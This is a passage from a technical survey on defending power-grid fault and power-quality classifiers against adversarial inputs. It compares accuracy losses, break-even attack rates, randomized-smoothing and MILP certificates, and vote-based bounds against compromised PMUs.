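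Small datasets can also hide the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training. When Tsipras and colleagues had few training images, particularly of handwritten digits, adversarial training raised clean accuracy by acting as extra data. The loss appeared as the training set grew. The small-dataset effect might explain the slight gains in the FaultGuard study, if they are not due to chance.

### Reported losses

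The table compares clean scores before and after each defence. The purification scores are F1 scores, and the others are accuracies.

| Study and defence | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niazazari and Livani, retraining | 99.5% | Not reported | Unknown |
| Ozdagli and colleagues, retraining | 82.0% or 83.2% | 80.8% to 82.7% | −2.5 to +0.7 |
| Tian and colleagues, one extra epoch | 98.5% | 91.1% | −7.4 |
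| Tian and colleagues, ten extra epochs | 98.5% | 83.1% | −15.3 |
| FaultGuard, adversarial training, fault type | 60.4% | 61.8% | +1.4 |
| FaultGuard, adversarial training, fault zone | 95.8% | 96.5% | +0.7 |
| FaultGuard, detector | No rejections | False rejection rate not reported | Unknown |
| Wang and colleagues, adversarial training | Not reported | 96.7% | Unknown |
| Cheng and colleagues, diffusion | 96.7% | 96.1% | −0.6 |
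| Cheng and colleagues, SVD | 96.7% | 95.0% | −1.7 |
| Cheng and colleagues, other three filters | 96.7% | 95.1% to 96.7% | −1.6 to 0 |

Tian and colleagues report by far the largest losses, but these would be only 0.9 points after one epoch and 8.9 after ten if measured against the 92.0% average of their ordinary training runs. *QSTAformer* reports that adversarial training lowered accuracy by no more than 5% on the related task of assessing voltage stability.

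### How common attacks must be

Let q be the share of inputs that an attacker alters, c the loss of clean accuracy and g the gain in accuracy under attack. The defence causes extra errors on a share c(1 − q) of all inputs and prevents errors on a share gq. It improves overall accuracy when

gq > c(1 − q), or q > c / (c + g)

After ten epochs of Tian and colleagues' retraining, c is 15.3 points and g is 91.2, so the break-even share is 15.3 / 106.5, or about 14%. If attackers alter fewer than one signal in seven, the original network makes fewer mistakes than the retrained one. The next table applies the formula to four cases and treats F1 as accuracy, which is a reasonable approximation for the PMU data because its four classes are nearly equal in size.

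| Defence and attack | Clean loss, c | Gain under attack, g | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining, ten epochs, DeepFool-type | 15.3 | 91.2 | 14% |
| Retraining, one epoch, DeepFool-type | 7.4 | 88.0 | 8% |
| SVD, C&W | 1.7 | 71.6 | 2.3% |
| Diffusion, C&W | 0.6 | 82.9 | 0.7% |

The figure for diffusion depends on about three test windows. One window more or fewer would move it to roughly 1% or 0.5%.

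A lower break-even share does not necessarily mean a better defence. The low-pass filter breaks even at 0.9% under C&W, well below SVD, because it lowers clean F1 by only 0.3 points, but it restores far fewer attacked windows. SVD loses 1.4 points more than the filter on clean data and gains 37.7 points more under attack. Applying the same formula to these differences shows that SVD is the better choice once attackers alter more than about 3.6% of windows.

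#### The effect of static tests

All four break-even shares rely on static tests, which tend to overstate the gain g and so make the shares too low. If ten epochs of retraining gained only 20 points against an adaptive attack, the break-even share would rise from 14% to 43%.

When one reading was blocked in Ozdagli and colleagues' tests, retraining gained about 49 points against the old attacks but only 8 against fresh ones. Measured from the higher of their two baselines, it lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points. Retraining would then be worthwhile if the attacker is active at least about 3% of the time, based on the old attacks, or 14%, based on the fresh ones. With the lower baseline, there is almost no loss of clean accuracy and both thresholds are close to zero.

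Adversarial training can also bring no gain under attack. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) tested detectors of false data on three simulated grids. Adversarially trained detectors scored between 0.895 and 0.989 on legitimate measurements and ordinary false data, but zero on adversarial false data. When there is no gain, any loss of clean accuracy puts the break-even share at 100%.

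Even a real gain may shrink after deployment. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) points out that attackers often have a long time to study a model in use on the grid, and argues that hardening it once is generally not enough.

### When attacks are rare but expensive

The formula so far gives every error the same weight. If an error on an attacked input costs r times as much as one on a clean input, the condition becomes

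q > c / (c + rg)

Suppose a classifier labels a million inputs, an attacker alters 100 of them, and each error on an attacked input does as much harm as 1,000 errors on clean inputs. Ten epochs of retraining would prevent 91 errors on attacked inputs, equivalent to 91,000 clean errors, but would cause about 153,000 extra clean errors, so the defence would do more harm than good. One epoch would prevent the equivalent of 88,000 clean errors and cause about 74,000, so it would be narrowly worthwhile.

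Diffusion purification would do much better at the same attack rate. It would cause about 6,000 clean errors but prevent the equivalent of 83,000, so it would be worthwhile at any cost ratio above about 72. If an adaptive attack reduced its gain to 20 points, the ratio would have to exceed 300.

A high cost ratio needs some justification, because a missed line fault does the same damage whether or not an attacker caused the miss. Errors under attack may do more damage on average because the attacker chooses the event and the moment, while in many ordinary errors the classifier only confuses two mild disturbances. The ratio is lower if the defence also makes the classifier miss more genuine faults.

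### Losses on rare events

Overall accuracy can hide a large drop in accuracy on a rare class. In the eastern dataset from the 2022 Riverside study, only 84 of 1,147 windows are generator events, so a test set of 230 windows would contain about 17. If a defence made the classifier miss five more of them, overall accuracy would fall by about 2 percentage points, but accuracy on generator events would fall by about 29.

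Even when classes are equal in size, overall accuracy can hide a large loss on one of them. Each of Tian and colleagues' 17 classes makes up 5.9% of the signals, so the 7.4-point loss after one epoch could include complete failure on one type of disturbance. They do not give results for each class after retraining.

Their results for the original network show how unevenly errors can be spread across classes. Under the universal perturbation, the network labelled signals from each of the other 16 classes as "notch" (a brief, repeated dip in the waveform) more often than the one in 17 expected by chance. Most genuine notch signals kept their correct label, so accuracy on that class alone would have been a very misleading measure of the attack.

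Wang and colleagues report their results by stage. On clean data, their classifier identifies the affected inverter with 97.4% accuracy and the failed switch with 99.2%. They do not report accuracy for each of the 25 conditions, so a weakness on one switch could go unnoticed.

The mix of events matters too, because events make up a far larger share of test sets than of live data. Diffusion purification led to about three more misclassified windows in Cheng and colleagues' test set, which has roughly 119 windows of normal operation and 117 oscillations. If all three were normal windows, a system that labelled a new 12-second window every 12 seconds could raise about 180 extra false alarms a day. If all three were oscillations, it would raise no extra false alarms but miss about one more oscillation in every 39.

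## Certified robustness bounds

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated distance can change the label. The two main ways to obtain one are randomized smoothing and exact verification. Randomized smoothing works for a classifier of any size, but its guarantee holds only with high probability. Exact verification gives certainty, but only for fairly small networks.

Searches of preprints, including those from 2025 and 2026, found no certificate of either kind for a classifier of faults, other grid events or power quality disturbances. One may still exist, for instance in a journal paper without a preprint.

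### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns an existing classifier f into a new, smoothed classifier g. To label an input x, g adds random noise to many copies of x, runs f on each copy and returns the most common label. With unlimited copies, this is

g(x) = the class c for which f(x + η) = c is most probable, where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

The noise η is independent for each value in the input and has a standard deviation of σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, considered a classifier f that returns the top class with probability at least p_A and any other class with probability at most p_B. They proved that no change with an L2 norm below

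R = (σ / 2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can alter g's label. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.999) is 3.09. In practice, p_B is simply set to 1 − p_A, and the radius becomes σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With noise of 0.1, a 90% vote gives a radius of 0.13 and a 99.9% vote gives 0.31.

The proof is based on the classifier f that is easiest to fool for a given p_A. An attacker who adds δ to the input shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The share of wrong labels grows fastest if f has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ, with all the wrong labels on the side towards which the cloud moves. That boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from the centre of the cloud, so the centre has to move that far before half of the copies get the wrong label. For any other classifier with the same p_A, the required shift is at least as large. Cohen and colleagues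 also proved that nobody can certify a larger region without knowing more about f.

The theorem assumes nothing about f, so f could include a filter such as Cheng and colleagues' diffusion purifier. The purifier's two distance theorems do not provide a certificate, but an operator could get one by repeating the purification with many draws of noise and taking a vote among the resulting classifications.

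#### The limits of sampling

The operator cannot compute p_A exactly for a neural network and has to estimate it. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top class, then 100,000 new copies to count how often f returns that class. From this count they calculate a lower confidence bound on p_A. If the bound is above one half, the procedure returns a radius; otherwise it abstains. They allow a 0.1% chance of a false certificate for each input.

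Even if every copy gets the same label, a finite sample leaves p_A uncertain, which caps the radius. The table applies their formula with the same 0.1% risk.

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower bound on p_A | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 3.81σ |

Certifying one ImageNet photograph with a ResNet-50 took 110 seconds. The Riverside group's PMU classifier is based on the same network, so certifying its test set of about 494 windows would take 15 hours at that speed.

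An operator who needs only a label can use far fewer copies. With 100 copies, a prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies it abstained on 1%. An attacker can make the classifier abstain with a perturbation slightly smaller than the certified radius, which can split the votes almost evenly. As with a rejection by an anomaly detector, an abstention could hide a brief fault.

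The certificate also applies to the ideal g, which cannot be run because it needs unlimited copies. The practical version may give different labels to the same input near a decision boundary, as Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) point out in *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*. They ran three query-based attacks on smoothed ImageNet classifiers, and the attacks needed changes at least 30 times larger than the certified radii. A small certified radius therefore does not mean that a small change will fool the classifier, at least when the attacker sees only the labels. Using fewer copies made these attacks harder, because the random labels near the boundary disrupted the search, but it also makes the certified radius smaller.

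Rounding in computer arithmetic can make a certificate false. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, built a classifier that checks whether a number's last digits are consistent with noise having been added to one particular value. Smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 around that value, although a point about 0.8 away has a different label. They designed this classifier to produce a false certificate. For the ordinary image classifiers they tested, a corrected procedure gave almost the same certificates as the usual one, with almost no extra computation.

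Errors can also come from the software that computes a certificate. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found that earlier programs for another type of certificate contained errors an attacker could exploit. They wrote a replacement and formally proved its code correct.

#### The cost in accuracy

More noise increases the radius only if f classifies the noisy event correctly. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained f on noisy copies, but accuracy still fell as noise increased. On ImageNet, noise of 0.25 gave 67% accuracy, and 49% of images were correctly labelled and certified to a radius of 0.5. Noise of 1.0 gave 44% accuracy, and 12% of images were correctly labelled and certified to a radius of 3. Maho and colleagues smoothed a network without retraining it and lost 3% accuracy with noise of 0.05 and 12% with noise of 0.15.

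*Machine Learning Enhanced Laser Spectroscopy for Multi-Species Gas Detection* (2026) applies the method beyond images, to a classifier that identifies gases from laser measurements, and describes the same trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

### Exact verification

Exact verification treats the trained network as a set of equations and searches every input within the budget. Most modern networks consist of neurons that each compute a weighted sum ẑ and pass on z = max(ẑ, 0), an operation known as a ReLU. Everything else in a simple network is linear, so the verifier only has to rewrite the ReLUs. Suppose ẑ always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The verifier introduces a variable r that must be 0 or 1, and requires

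z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ, z ≤ u·r, z ≤ ẑ − l·(1 − r)

If r is 0, these conditions force z to be 0. If r is 1, they force z to equal ẑ. The network thus becomes a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For an input x₀ that the network assigns to class 1, the verifier solves

minimise y₁ − y₂ over x, subject to the network's constraints and |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

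where y₁ and y₂ are the network's scores for the two classes. If the minimum is positive, class 1 wins everywhere within the budget and the label can't change. If it is negative, the solution is an input that changes the label, and no attack with the same budget could lower the score difference further. A network with 17 classes needs 16 such problems, one for each wrong label. The verifier can also minimise ε itself, subject to y₂ ≥ y₁, to find the exact distance to the nearest change of label.

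The number of on-off combinations grows quickly with the number of neurons, as in the Vanderbilt study's integer program. Three layers of 50 neurons have about 10⁴⁵ combinations. Solvers can rule out most of them without examining them, but in the worst case the time grows exponentially with the number of neurons. A small budget helps because the verifier can often show that a neuron's sum keeps the same sign throughout that budget, so the neuron needs no r. The result is exact only if the search runs to the end.

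*Closing the Loop* (Stiasny, Chevalier and colleagues, 2022), a framework for machine learning in power systems, describes optimisation problems that contain a neural network as nearly intractable once the network has thousands of neurons. It also cites work that verified specially trained networks with more than 1,000 ReLUs in tens of seconds. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no exact certification method had been shown to work on networks with more than about 100,000 neuron outputs. If the Riverside classifier has the standard first layer of a ResNet-50, that layer alone produces about 242,000 outputs for a western PMU window.

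### Verified classifiers of grid operating points

*Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis, 2019) is the closest published work on power grids. Its networks label operating points as safe or unsafe. An operating point is a set of generator outputs, sometimes with loads or voltage settings, and it is safe if the grid would stay within its limits after losing any one of a list of lines. Two of the four test cases use the simplified DC model of power flow, and two use the full AC equations.

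| Test grid | Security test | Inputs | Hidden layers | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 buses | DC | 4 | 3 layers of 50 neurons | 97.8% |
| 162 buses | DC | 17 | 4 layers of 100 neurons | 99.4% |
| 14 buses | AC, plus stability after small disturbances | 4 | 3 layers of 50 neurons | 99.8% |
| 162 buses | AC, with uncertain generation and demand | 29 | 3 layers of 100 neurons | 90.5% |

The 99.8% is less impressive than it looks, because always answering "unsafe" would score 99.0%.

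In all four networks, the researchers set 80% of the weights to zero and retrained the rest. This made verification much faster. One proof for the 9-bus network took 2.1 seconds instead of 473, and accuracy fell by only half a point. For the 162-bus DC case, the solver found no answer for the full network within 50 minutes but found one for the sparse network in 22 seconds.

#### The proven regions

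Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis scaled every input to between 0 and 1 and measured distance by the largest change to any input. Their sparse neural network for the 9-bus system provably labels every point within 0.487 of maximum generation and load as unsafe. The truly unsafe region extends to 0.537, so the network slightly underestimates its size.

The network provably classifies every input within a distance of 0.327 from zero generation and load as safe, but the truly safe region extends only to 0.317. The network therefore misclassifies some inputs in the certified region. A certificate proves that the label stays the same, which is only useful if the label is correct throughout the region.

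Some of the inputs in these regions are physically impossible. In the 162-bus DC case, the network provably labelled every input within 0.594 of zero generation as unsafe, compared with a true distance of 0.662. Requiring total generation to match demand within the limits of the balancing generator raised the proven distance to 0.652, because it excluded impossible inputs that the network had misclassified.

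Robustness differed greatly between the networks. For the 162-bus DC case, over 99% of test points kept their correct label under every change of up to 1%. For the 162-bus AC case, the solver found adversarial examples for 4.2% of test points with changes of up to 0.1%, and for 31.6% with changes of up to 1%. The network misclassified another 9.5% of the points without any perturbation.

#### The effect of retraining

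For the 9-bus grid, the researchers also used the verifier to search around all 8,500 training points, then retrained the network with the 1,152 adversarial examples they found added to the training data. Accuracy on unperturbed test points rose from 97.8% to 99.5%. The share of test points with an adversarial example fell from 1.3% to 0.7% at a perturbation budget of 1%, and from 2.9% to 0.9% at what appears to be a budget of 10%, though the paper prints 1% for both. The solver searched the retrained network itself, so these figures avoid the weakness of tests that replay attacks found on the original network.

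Retraining improved clean accuracy here, whereas Tian and colleagues' retraining lowered it, possibly because Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis could calculate the true label of every altered point from the power flow equations. Each adversarial example was therefore also a new, correctly labelled point near the security boundary. An engineer who alters a recorded fault usually has to assume that its label is still correct. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis did not test whether adding 1,152 ordinary new points would have helped as much.

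#### How event classification differs

These networks receive at most 29 numbers that describe the grid at one moment, and choose between two labels. A western PMU window has 59,040 numbers, and the network that labels it is much deeper. Perturbing an input to the smaller networks, such as a generator's output, moves the grid to a different operating point, where the correct label may be different. But an attacker who falsifies the record of a line fault does not change what happened on the line, so the correct label stays the same.

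### Verification of larger networks

Newer methods save time by calculating bounds on the neural network's output instead of solving the MILP exactly. *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control* (Su and Zhao, 2024) applies one of these methods, α,β-CROWN, to a neural network that estimates whether the generators in a 500-bus model of western South Carolina's grid will stay synchronised after a large disturbance.

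CROWN bounds each ReLU between two straight lines, one above it and one below. If the ReLU's input ẑ lies between −1 and 3, the upper line is 0.75(ẑ + 1), which allows an output of up to 0.75 at ẑ = 0, where the true output is zero. The verifier carries these bounds through the network to get a lower limit on the final score. A positive limit completes the proof, but the network may still be robust if the limit is negative, because the lines may have been too loose. α-CROWN tightens the limit by adjusting the slopes of the lower lines, and β-CROWN splits uncertain neurons into the cases ẑ ≥ 0 and ẑ < 0. Graphics processors can handle many of these cases at once.

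Su and Zhao apply the method to a range of possible errors in forecasts of renewable generation and demand. They use the result to adjust the safety margin while choosing generator outputs, and report that the verified plan costs only slightly more.

In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) present a general verification tool that calculates a set containing every output a network could produce. They tested it on three graph networks that predict voltages on a 24-bus grid and whose structure follows the grid's connections. The tool also supports networks for time series of varying length and has a sampling mode for networks too large for a proof.

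Some of these features would suit event classifiers, but bounds calculated layer by layer tend to loosen as a network gets deeper. A verifier would probably return "unknown" for an ordinary ResNet-50 on a full PMU window. A power quality network with 640 inputs is a more realistic target, particularly if the engineer trains it to be easy to verify.

### Two illustrative bounds

The following two figures are calculated from Cohen and colleagues' formula, not measured in experiments. Both assume that f gives the same label to at least 99.9% of noisy copies, which makes the certified radius 3.09 times the standard deviation of the noise. Nobody appears to have measured whether a grid event classifier would label noisy copies this consistently.

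Cheng and colleagues' purifier adds noise of about 0.082 to each of the 59,040 values in a PMU window. If one class gets 99.9% of the vote, this noise gives a certified radius of about 0.25. Their FGSM perturbation has an L2 norm of 12.1, about 48 times that radius. A change with a norm of 0.25, spread evenly over the window, would alter each value by about 0.001.

The noise would need a standard deviation of 3.9 to cover the FGSM attack at the same vote, nearly four times the typical value of about 1 in a scaled window. A moderate increase in noise may still be possible, because many PMUs record the same event over many time steps and a classifier trained on noisy windows could learn to average over these measurements. A standard deviation of 0.5 would give a radius of 1.5, nearly three times the norm (0.53) of the perturbation that fooled the group's undefended classifier in one example.

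Computing time need not be an obstacle. If about 6,900 copies all get the same label, that is enough to establish a 99.9% vote with a 0.1% risk of error. At the speed that Cohen and colleagues report for ImageNet, classifying them would take under 8 seconds, which is shorter than the 12-second window.

Fooling Tian and colleagues' power-quality classifier took a change to the waveform with an L2 norm of about 0.09 before retraining and 0.27 after. If 99.9% of noisy copies get the same label, certifying a 640-sample waveform against the larger change takes added noise of about 0.09 per sample. This is roughly four times the measurement noise in their signals at a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels, which is about 0.022 per sample. Certifying against the smaller change takes added noise of only 0.029 per sample, or 1.3 times the measurement noise.

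These noise levels look much more manageable. Noise of 0.09 per sample would shift an estimate of the waveform's amplitude by only about 0.005 over the whole signal, or 0.016 over a single cycle, so the network should still recognise most sags and swells. Notches and short transients occupy few samples and would be harder to recognise, so the certificates might be weakest for those classes.

### Which changes should a certificate cover?

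A limit on the norm treats every direction of change alike, but some large changes to a waveform leave its correct label the same. For example, starting Tian and colleagues' recording one sample (0.3 milliseconds) later changes a normal waveform by an L2 norm of about 1.8, more than six times the 0.27 above.

Some small changes alter the correct label, such as those that turn a sag into an interruption. Lowering the voltage during a one-cycle sag from 11% to 9% of normal crosses the limit between the two, and this change has a norm of only 0.11. A certificate with a radius of 0.27 around that sag would therefore guarantee that the classifier mislabels some interruptions as sags.

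Norms are also a poor match for the access an intruder might have. Someone who controls a single PMU can alter only 1,440 of the 59,040 values in a window, but can replace them completely. Changing each by 1 gives a norm of 38, while the radius of 0.25 covers an average change of only 0.007 per value at that PMU. Chen and colleagues modelled this situation more closely by limiting both the size of each change and the share of samples that the attacker could alter. Their attack changed only 10% of the samples, by 0.03 each, and made a power quality network label impulses and distortions as normal, although a technician could still have recognised them.

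Certified regions can have other shapes. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) reports that smoothing with different amounts of noise in different directions can certify stretched regions, and that another method enlarges the region in directions in which natural data does not vary. That could suit PMU data, where a few shared patterns account for most of the variation. A MILP can also include physical conditions if they are linear and still hold during the event, as Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis did with the power balance.

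#### A bound on compromised sensors

A more useful guarantee for an operator might be that the label can't change if an attacker controls up to k PMUs, however much he alters their data. A simple vote can provide this. The operator divides the PMUs into separate groups, trains one classifier for each group and takes the most common label. Each PMU then affects only one vote. If the winning label has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the result is safe against any k compromised PMUs as long as

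n₁ − n₂ > 2k

because changing one vote reduces the lead by at most two. Suppose an operator divides 41 PMUs into ten groups and nine of them vote for "oscillation". The lead is eight votes, so the label would survive the loss of any three PMUs. With one recorder at each of three locations, as in Niazazari and Livani's study, a unanimous vote would survive the loss of one.

This kind of bound requires no limit on the size of the changes and no random sampling, and it works for networks of any size. It would also address the threat that Bahwal and colleagues demonstrated, in which the attacker controls only a few PMUs. But the groups must not share any processing that depends on the data, such as sorting PMUs by correlation or extracting modes from all of them together, because one compromised PMU could then affect several votes.

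Clean accuracy would again fall, because each classifier receives data from only part of the grid. A change in frequency spreads across the whole system, so most groups should detect it. But a local voltage event might be visible to only one or two groups, and the others would outvote them even without an attack. The bound also fails against an intruder in the control centre, which collects the data from all the PMUs.
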